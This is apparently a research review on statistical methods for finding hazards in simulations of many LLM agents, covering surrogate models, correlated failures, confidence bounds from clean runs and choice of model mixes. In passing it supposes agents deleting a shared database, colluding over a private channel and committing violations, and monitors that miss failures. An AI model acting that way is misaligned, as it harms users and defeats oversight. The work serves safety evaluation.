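Guan and colleagues simulated one billion agents in their system, Light Society, without using a language model during the run. 200 million of the agents were "influencers" who tried to change the opinions of the other 800 million. For each topic, the researchers first collected about 400,000 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash about how a person with a given background and opinion would respond to a given influencer. They trained a small neural network on these answers and used it to fill in a table for every combination of 10,000 influencer profiles, 10,000 target profiles and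 three possible opinions for each side. During the run, the program looked up the result of each encounter in this table.

The table has 900 million entries, so Gemini's answers could cover at most 0.04% of them directly. The small network supplied the rest, and no full model made any decisions during the billion-agent run.

### Replacing agents with a formula

Itkin tried an even simpler surrogate on several published simulations. He asked a language model, usually DeepSeek, a few hundred to a few thousand questions based on a simulation's own prompts. He then fitted a formula with 2 to 12 adjustable numbers to the answers and used a laptop to run a population of agents that followed the formula. He fitted it only to individual decisions, so the behavior of the whole population was a separate test of the formula.

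| Simulation | Published outcome | Outcome with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| EconAgent (households in an economy) | Correlation of −0.62 between unemployment and inflation | −0.67 |
| Smallville (25 agents in a town) | 13 heard about a party and 5 came | 11.4 heard and 4.5 came, on average |
| LLMTraveler (commuters choosing routes) | Travel times mostly within 10% of the theoretical equilibrium | 4.7% above it |
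| TwinMarket (investors) | More extreme price moves than a bell curve would give | No excess of extreme moves |

The matches are less exact than they look. The Smallville figures depend on the assumption that each agent knows about six others. When Itkin varied that assumption, the number who heard about the party ranged from about 7 to 19. The EconAgent result depended on asking DeepSeek to reason before it answered. Without reasoning, the correlation was −0.43 with one wording and +0.04 with another. Turning off reasoning saves tokens, but here it weakened or removed the effect under study.

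EconAgent had also reproduced a correlation of −0.92 between unemployment and economic output. Itkin got −0.998 from households that decided whether to work by tossing a coin. The relation comes from the simulation's accounting, so it isn't evidence that the language model or the surrogate behaves realistically. Replacing the agents with coin tosses is a cheap test to run before paying for a large simulation.

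For research on hazards, the failure with TwinMarket is the most worrying, because extreme price moves are what a researcher would want to find. The formula captured the investors' tendency to follow trends and one another. Extreme moves appeared when Itkin made prices respond more strongly to trades, so the missing element was a property of the market, which asking the agents more questions would not have revealed.

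### How the surrogate's error changes with population size

Itkin also predicted how the gap between a population's behavior and that of a single average agent would change as the population grew. In his theory, this depends mainly on what the agents see. If they all react to the same figure, such as a national inflation rate, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, like the noise in Tanaka's naming game.

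If agents instead belong to communities that each get a different slant on the news, the error stops falling at a level that depends on the number of communities, because members added to a community share its slant. The error can even grow with N when agents react to their neighbors and a larger population brings more links. An average is especially misleading for a population split into two opposed camps, since it describes a moderate agent that may not exist.

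To test this, Itkin gave simulated households slightly wrong economic signals and used formulas fitted to DeepSeek's answers to calculate their responses. All five of his predictions about how much households would spend held. Two of the five about whether they would work failed:

- When each household misread the signal independently, the error should have shrunk as the population grew. It stayed at 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 households.
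- When households in a community shared a misreading, going from 5 to 80 communities should have cut the error to a quarter. It fell only by about half.

Itkin traced both failures to the shape of the response. The probability of working levels off near its maximum, so reading the signal too high raises it less than reading the signal too low lowers it. Suppose a household works with probability 90% if it reads the signal correctly, 94% if it reads it too high and 80% if it reads it too low. If half the households read it too high and half too low, 87% work on average, three points fewer than if all had read it correctly, and adding more households does not close that gap.

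More generally, extra agents stop helping much when the population reaches about

N* = v/m²,

where m is the average change in an agent's response due to misreading the signal, and v is the variance of that change. This was about 29 households for the work decision and 25,000 for spending.

Itkin worked out this explanation after the predictions failed, but it has some further support. The same curve implied that the error in the community test should fall by a factor of 2.0, and the measured factor was 1.93. Itkin acknowledges that he added the original predictions to his public code repository together with the results, so its history cannot show that the predictions came first.

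### How savings make agents more alike

A shared decision rule can make simulated agents fail together when the real agents would not. Suppose 1,000 traders are in the same situation, for which a model returns "sell" 10% of the time. If the program queries the model separately for each trader, about 100 sell, and the chance that they all do is practically zero. If it queries the model once and gives every trader the same answer, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 sell. The average number of sellers is 100 in both cases, but sharing the answer makes a crash possible.

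The program could instead store the model's most likely answer, but then nobody ever sells, and the simulation may hide a real danger. It can avoid both problems by storing the probability and drawing separately for each agent, as Flint and colleagues did in the naming game. However, no trader is then consistently more likely to sell than the rest.

Several large simulations reuse decisions across agents. AgentTorch, an epidemic simulation with 8.4 million agents, queries the model about types of people, such as age groups, and applies the answers to everyone of that type. Itkin found that this worked better with more types. In Light Society, a billion agents share 10,000 profiles, about 100,000 agents to each. The table gives one result for each combination of profiles and opinions, so agents with the same profile and opinion always respond identically to the same kind of influencer.

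Light Society can also make fewer model calls by reusing an answer when a new prompt is nearly identical to an earlier one. This is risky in a search for hazards. If one extra permission in its prompt makes an agent dangerous, the program might treat that prompt as a near-duplicate of a harmless agent's prompt and reuse the harmless agent's answer.

A surrogate can also get most individual answers right and still give a population the wrong behavior. If a model's opinion changes unpredictably in 10% of encounters, a surrogate that always predicts no change will be right 90% of the time, but opinions in its population will never move. Guan and colleagues found a milder case. When the question was whether humans will build a city on Mars, two versions of their small network had similar accuracy scores (0.843 and 0.835), but the share of encounters that changed an agent's opinion was off by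 7.1 percentage points in the first and 2.5 in the second. They recommend choosing a surrogate by both measures.

A formula fitted to a sample of agents' decisions is most likely to miss rare responses. Itkin estimates that one to two thousand decisions are enough to reproduce EconAgent's relation between unemployment and inflation. If one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, such as deleting a shared database, there is an 82% chance that a sample of 2,000 contains no such case and so provides no evidence that the response exists. A full run with 500,000 decisions would contain about 50. Even if the sample did include one, a formula with a few adjustable numbers could easily average it out.

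Running every agent on one small model is also cheaper. Zhang and colleagues loaded a copy of the same model onto each GPU, so any GPU could serve any agent. With several models, they would have had to divide the GPUs among the models, and some GPUs could have stood idle while others were overloaded. Even Emergence World, with only ten agents per town, used cheaper versions of some models. Giving copies of one model different backgrounds may not restore the lost variety, as Xiao and colleagues' tests of detailed personas showed.

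### Using surrogates and full agents together

Surrogates make many more and much longer runs possible. Guan and colleagues extended simulations of nine combinations of topics and starting opinions to 5,000 rounds, and in all nine the population kept a mixture of opinions instead of reaching consensus. They also repeated a billion-agent run five times, and the share of agents holding each opinion varied between runs by less than 0.01% of its average.

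That consistency shows the outcome did not depend on which influencers happened to be active. But all five runs used the same table and would repeat any error in it, so their agreement is not evidence that the outcome is right. For the same reason, extra runs can reveal a rare combination of events but not a response that the surrogate never gives.

Researchers can check for such errors by having full agents make some or all of the surrogate's decisions. In a network of 10,000 agents, Guan and colleagues had the surrogate make 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the decisions, and opinions followed similar paths each time. This is good evidence that the surrogate preserves the overall trend. A check for hazards would also need to compare how often full agents and surrogates take a dangerous action, and how often many of them do so at once.

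Checking individual decisions is cheap. About 30,000 questions give a 95% chance of seeing a response that occurs once in 10,000, and they would cost around $3.35 at the price Itkin paid. It is harder to know which situation to ask about, since the dangerous one may arise only after a long series of interactions. Researchers could run the surrogate population many times, save the most unusual situations it reaches, and ask full agents what they would do there. If the answers differ from the surrogate's, researchers can add them to its training data before the next round of runs.

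## Dividing a fixed budget and reading a null result

Surrogates can help researchers find suspicious situations, but confirming a hazard requires runs with full agents. A fixed budget has to be divided among larger populations, more mixes of models and more replicates.

### The run as the unit of evidence

Suppose that 1,000 trading agents spend a simulated year in one market, and the market does not crash. The researcher has 1,000 account histories but only one observation of whether such a market crashes. Extra agents add some information about how often an individual agent misbehaves, but copies of one model add much less than the same number of independent agents would.

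Pseudoreplication means counting related observations as if they were independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to summarize each run with one number and calculate averages and error margins from those numbers.

The 50 runs of the six-model market in *Machine Spirits* produced about 15,000 price forecasts, and bubbles formed in 26 of the runs. If each run counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a bubble is about 39–65%. Counting each of the 300 agents separately would narrow the interval to 46–58%, but the six agents in each market share one outcome, so they aren't independent observations.

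Interaction can also change the agents themselves. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026), eight copies of a Qwen model spent 30 rounds discussing in pairs how to divide a budget, and took a ten-question personality test before and after. Their scores moved about 0.18 points per trait further than those of copies that had the same briefs but no discussion.

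Talking to others may not have been the main cause of the shift in personality scores. Copies that wrote private reflections instead shifted about three-quarters as far, and chance could explain the remaining difference. A larger average shift also doesn't show that copies in the same run shifted together. The case for counting runs doesn't depend on this experiment, because agents that interact share a history whether or not it changes their personality scores.

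The number of runs also limits what a comparison can show. In one of the two budget scenarios, all eight runs with discussion had a larger average shift than any of the five without. Thirteen runs can be split into groups of eight and five in 1,287 ways, so chance alone would produce this result about once in 1,287 tries. With three runs on each side, only 20 splits are possible, and a two-sided test based on them can't give a p-value below 0.10, however many agents each run contains. Some studies, such as *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), still use three replicates per condition by default.

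### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that a hazard occurs in each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs all stay clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation holds for large n because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the hazard were more frequent than the bound, it would be absent from fewer than 5% of such experiments.

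Ten clean runs give a bound of 26% (the shortcut gives 30%). If a disaster has a 10% chance of occurring in each run, there is about a 35% chance that it won't occur in any of ten runs. The bound falls to 1% after 300 clean runs. It is 95% after a single clean run, whether that run had ten agents or 10,000.

These numbers apply to each condition separately. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that manage computer networks, budgets a few hundred runs per condition for any claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) suggests saving money by adding runs only while the target still looks achievable. If researchers check their results repeatedly and stop when the results look good, they need a bound that accounts for this.

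*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives such a bound for a different quantity, the probability of encountering a type of failure not yet seen in testing. A standard estimate of this probability is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 50 runs show four types of failure once each, the next run has roughly an 8% chance of showing a new type. Researchers can therefore record many failures and still have good reason to expect new types.

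### How many runs a comparison needs

Comparing hazard rates in two populations usually takes more runs than putting a bound on the rate in one. Suppose a hazard occurs in 10% of single-model runs and 20% of mixed runs. Researchers would need about 200 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ten runs of each, they would probably find no significant difference, even though the hazard is twice as common in mixed runs.

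Choosing the number of runs is a long-standing problem in agent-based modelling, which simulates populations of much simpler agents. Secchi and Seri (2016) reviewed such studies in management research and found that most had too few runs to detect effects reliably, while some had more than they needed. Too many runs can also mislead, because a modeller can make almost any difference statistically significant by running the simulation enough times (*When is Enough Enough?*, 2026). The size of the difference and its confidence interval are more informative than its significance.

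*Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019) describes how to choose the number of runs from the simulation's own variability. Its worked example compared 20 groups of runs at each of five group sizes, from 1 to 300, to find the smallest size at which the groups gave similar results. That size was 100 runs, but finding it took 9,120 runs in total. Running that many may be practical with surrogates but rarely is with language-model agents. Even if typical results are stable, rare disasters can go unseen, since 100 runs have a 37% chance of missing a hazard that occurs in 1% of runs.

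Researchers can learn more from each run by exposing both populations to the same events, as *ANI-Gamut* plans to do with network faults. They can then look at the events that made only one population fail, and chance differences in which events each population faced won't affect the comparison.

### Why researchers cannot try every mix

To count the ways of running ten agents on four models, imagine the agents in a line with three dividers between the models. Each composition corresponds to a choice of three divider positions out of 13, so there are

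13! / (3! × 10!) = 286 compositions.

Five replicates of each composition would take 1,430 runs. Even if all five runs of a composition were clean, its failure rate could be as high as 45%. If all 1,430 runs were clean, they would put the average failure rate across compositions below about 0.2%, but a single composition could still fail much more often than that.

The count also leaves out which agent gets which model. Each of the ten agents in Emergence World has a different role, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to assign four models, of which Akkil and colleagues tried five.

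Cheaper designs cover selected parts of this space:

| Design for ten agents and four models | Compositions | Runs at five replicates each |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent on the same model | 4 | 20 |
| Nine agents on one model and one on another | 12 | 60 |
| Every split between two models, plus the single-model populations | 58 | 290 |
| All compositions | 286 | 1,430 |

Single-model baselines are the natural place to start because they show how each model behaves among its own copies, which is needed to interpret any mixture. They cannot show how a model responds to different models. In *Machine Spirits*, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini behaved almost identically in single-model markets, where both kept prices at or near the asset's fundamental value of 60. When a single agent of either model traded with five bubble-prone Qwen agents, it started following the trend. Gemini made the price swings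 worse and earned an average of 536 points per period, while GPT-5 Mini dampened them and earned 320.

Replacing one agent at a time found that difference using little of the budget, but it would miss a failure that occurs only when two or more agents use the new model. Varying one model's share of the agents from 0% to 100% can find such a threshold. This sweep may need to be repeated from different starting states, because the share needed to overturn a convention depends on which convention is already in place, according to *Indirect tipping* (2026). A coarse sweep may also fail to locate the threshold. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared populations made up entirely of language-model agents with ones in which 20% of agents chose at random. Testing only two shares in this way can show that the share matters, but not where behavior changes.

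Even a complete set of two-model sweeps omits the 228 compositions with three or four models. A search can reach some of them by starting with the worst mix found so far, switching one or two agents to a different model, and keeping the change if the outcome gets worse. This resembles the imitation among users that Willis and colleagues simulated, except that it selects for harm instead of earnings.

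Searching for the most dangerous mixes tends to overstate their danger. If all 286 mixes failed in 10% of runs and each were run five times, about two would fail at least three times by chance. Researchers therefore need to rerun the worst mixes and should estimate their failure rates only from the new runs.

Changing the models can also change which model gets which prompt. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) criticizes earlier work on agent diversity for not controlling for the underlying model. *Physics of Agents* (2026) gave each of 32 personas to one GPT agent and one DeepSeek agent in a group of 64, so the two halves differed only in their model. Rotating the models through the roles in Emergence World would also separate the effect of the model from that of the role.

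Changing one thing at a time can also miss interactions, a weakness well known from sensitivity analysis in agent-based modelling. Suppose that sellers collude only if they have a private channel and one of them runs on a certain model. Adding either one alone would have no effect, so it is worth testing at least the most plausible combinations.

### One budget spent three ways

Suppose that a team can afford 10,000 agent-runs, where one agent-run is one agent taking part in one run, and that each costs the same in any population. It could spend them on:

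- one run with 10,000 copies of a single model;
- 1,000 runs with ten copies of that model;
- ten populations at two sizes, with 20 runs of ten agents and eight runs of 100 agents for each. The ten populations are the four single-model ones and an even split for each of the six pairs of models.

The table gives each plan's chance of showing four imaginary hazards at least once.

| Hazard | One large run | 1,000 small runs | Several sizes and mixes |
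|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes 1% of runs in any population | 1% | Over 99.9% | 94% |
| Strikes half of runs with at least 50 agents | 50% | 0% | Over 99.9% |
| Strikes every run with at least 5,000 agents | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Strikes 5% of runs split evenly between two particular models | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Only the large run can show a hazard that appears only in very large populations, but it will almost certainly miss a rare one. If the 1,000 small runs are all clean, they put the failure rate of that ten-agent population below 0.3%, but they don't test larger or mixed populations. The third plan finds the widest range of hazards but measures each population imprecisely. For a single mix, the upper bound on the failure rate is 14% after 20 clean runs with ten agents, and 31% after eight clean runs with 100 agents. This plan also misses any hazard that requires three models or an uneven split.

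The third plan is the best first step for a team that knows little about its system. If one of the populations fails, the team can spend its next budget replicating that population. A team that knows it will deploy ten copies of one model has good reason to choose the small runs.

Large populations often get the fewest replicates because they cost the most to run. In the simulated job markets of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), the basic comparison of models had ten runs per condition and the tests of scale had five. That may be enough to compare average earnings, but a hazard that doesn't appear in five runs could still occur in 45% of runs.

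### Expected mixes and extreme mixes

To estimate how often a hazard will occur, researchers need to simulate the population they expect in deployment. For an open marketplace, that means weighting the models by how many people use them.

If the future mix is uncertain, researchers can draw a new one for each replicate from a range of plausible mixes. After 300 runs without a failure, the chance of failure in a randomly drawn mix is below about 1%. But a mix that makes up 2% of the draws could still fail nearly half the time, so the 1% bound may not hold for a system with that particular mix.

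Deliberately extreme mixes are useful for discovering hazards and finding their causes. For example, a population could include a large stubborn minority, or half its agents could run on the most aggressive model available. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests adding a malfunctioning or hostile agent, withholding information from some agents, and interrupting their tools.

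Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains when stress tests are more informative than ordinary tests. If a stress test makes dangerous systems fail 90% of the time and safe ones 10%, a single clean result is nine times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. If the failure rates were instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean trials to provide equally strong evidence. A test that makes safe and dangerous systems fail equally often cannot distinguish them, however high that failure rate is.

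A failure in an extreme mix doesn't show how often the expected mix will fail. Intermediate mixes can also fail even when tests at both extremes find no failures. The unequal deals in Anthropic's marketplace, for example, required strong and weak agents in the same market.

### Reading a null result

Suppose there are no mass failures in 300 runs, each with ten copies of one model and lasting 15 simulated days. This result supports the claim that mass failure occurs in at most about 1% of runs with the same model, population size, prompt, tools and duration. It does not bound the failure rate for 100 agents, a mixed population or the next version of the model.

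How long a simulation runs can matter as much as its population size. If the mixed town in Emergence World had stopped after nine days, its Claude agents would have had no violations.

The bound also depends on how well researchers can detect the hazard. If a language model reads the logs and catches only 60% of mass failures, 300 apparently clean runs give a bound of about 1.7% instead of 1%. If the model shares a blind spot with the agents and never detects the failure, the runs give no bound.

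Zeros from different tests may not be comparable. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' reports and found that one report counted repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each. A rate reported as 0% without the number of trials may even be a small positive number rounded down.

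Applying a null result to an untested population requires further argument. A tested mechanism could support it, like the one researchers used to calculate results for large populations in the naming game. Evidence that the failure rate changes steadily with population size or a model's share of the population could also support it, although relying on such evidence is risky given the known thresholds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that certificates based on clean tests depend on assumptions about how results carry over that the tests do not check.

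*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends gathering such evidence in stages, from simple simulations to a realistic sandbox, a limited pilot and finally a monitored deployment. If the results of two stages disagree, the team should find out why before continuing. Reid and colleagues also advise starting with few agents and a limited set of actions, and adding more gradually. This limits the harm from unexpected failures, but finding no failures in an early stage doesn't justify skipping a later one, because some failures occur only with more agents or tools.

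The 2025 report also proposes multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. After a null result, the observed rate is zero and so is any multiple of it, so it makes more sense to multiply the upper bound. With 300 clean runs, the upper bound is about 1%, and a factor of five would raise it to 5%. The factor is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it can't account for a failure that the simulated population could not produce.

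Researchers can use real data to check whether a simulation can be trusted in this way. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with 30 separate 30-day periods on Voat, a real discussion site. It could therefore compare the variation between runs with the variation between real periods, as well as the averages. Reid and colleagues caution that the gap between tests and deployment is still wide for multi-agent systems, partly because realistic tests with enough repetitions can cost too much.

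Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, ask that exploratory social simulations give similar patterns across random seeds, prompt wordings and underlying models. The first two checks are just as useful in hazard simulations. But a hazard that appears with only one model may be real for anyone who deploys that model, so failing the third check is a reason to narrow the claim rather than discard it.

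Another proposed test is to replace the agents with ones that make each choice as often as the originals but do not respond to one another. If the collective pattern stays the same, interaction probably isn't its cause. To show that it stays the same, researchers need to decide in advance how small a difference counts as none, because a comparison with few runs can easily miss a large difference.

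### What a study should report

Readers can judge how far a result extends only if the study reports:

- **Runs:** how many complete runs each condition had, how researchers decided when to stop, and how many runs they discarded and why.
- **Population:** the number of agents and the exact model version, prompt, tools, memory, sampling settings and role of each, along with who could contact whom. Zheng and colleagues disclose that their DeepSeek runs with and without discussion used different model identifiers, so a change of model could explain part of that comparison.
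- **Environment:** the starting state, the resources per agent, the duration, and any events that researchers introduced.
- **Choice of mixes:** whether each mix represents an expected deployment, tests an extreme or came from a search, and which runs researchers used to confirm a hazard after finding it.
- **Hazard and detection:** what counted as a failure, whether researchers defined it before the runs, and how often their method misses known cases.
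- **Outcomes:** the result of every run, with intervals or upper bounds based on the number of runs. Publishing a single representative run, as Akkil and colleagues did for each town, is not enough.
- **Reach of the claim:** which deployments the result is supposed to cover, and the argument for any size, mix or duration that researchers did not run.
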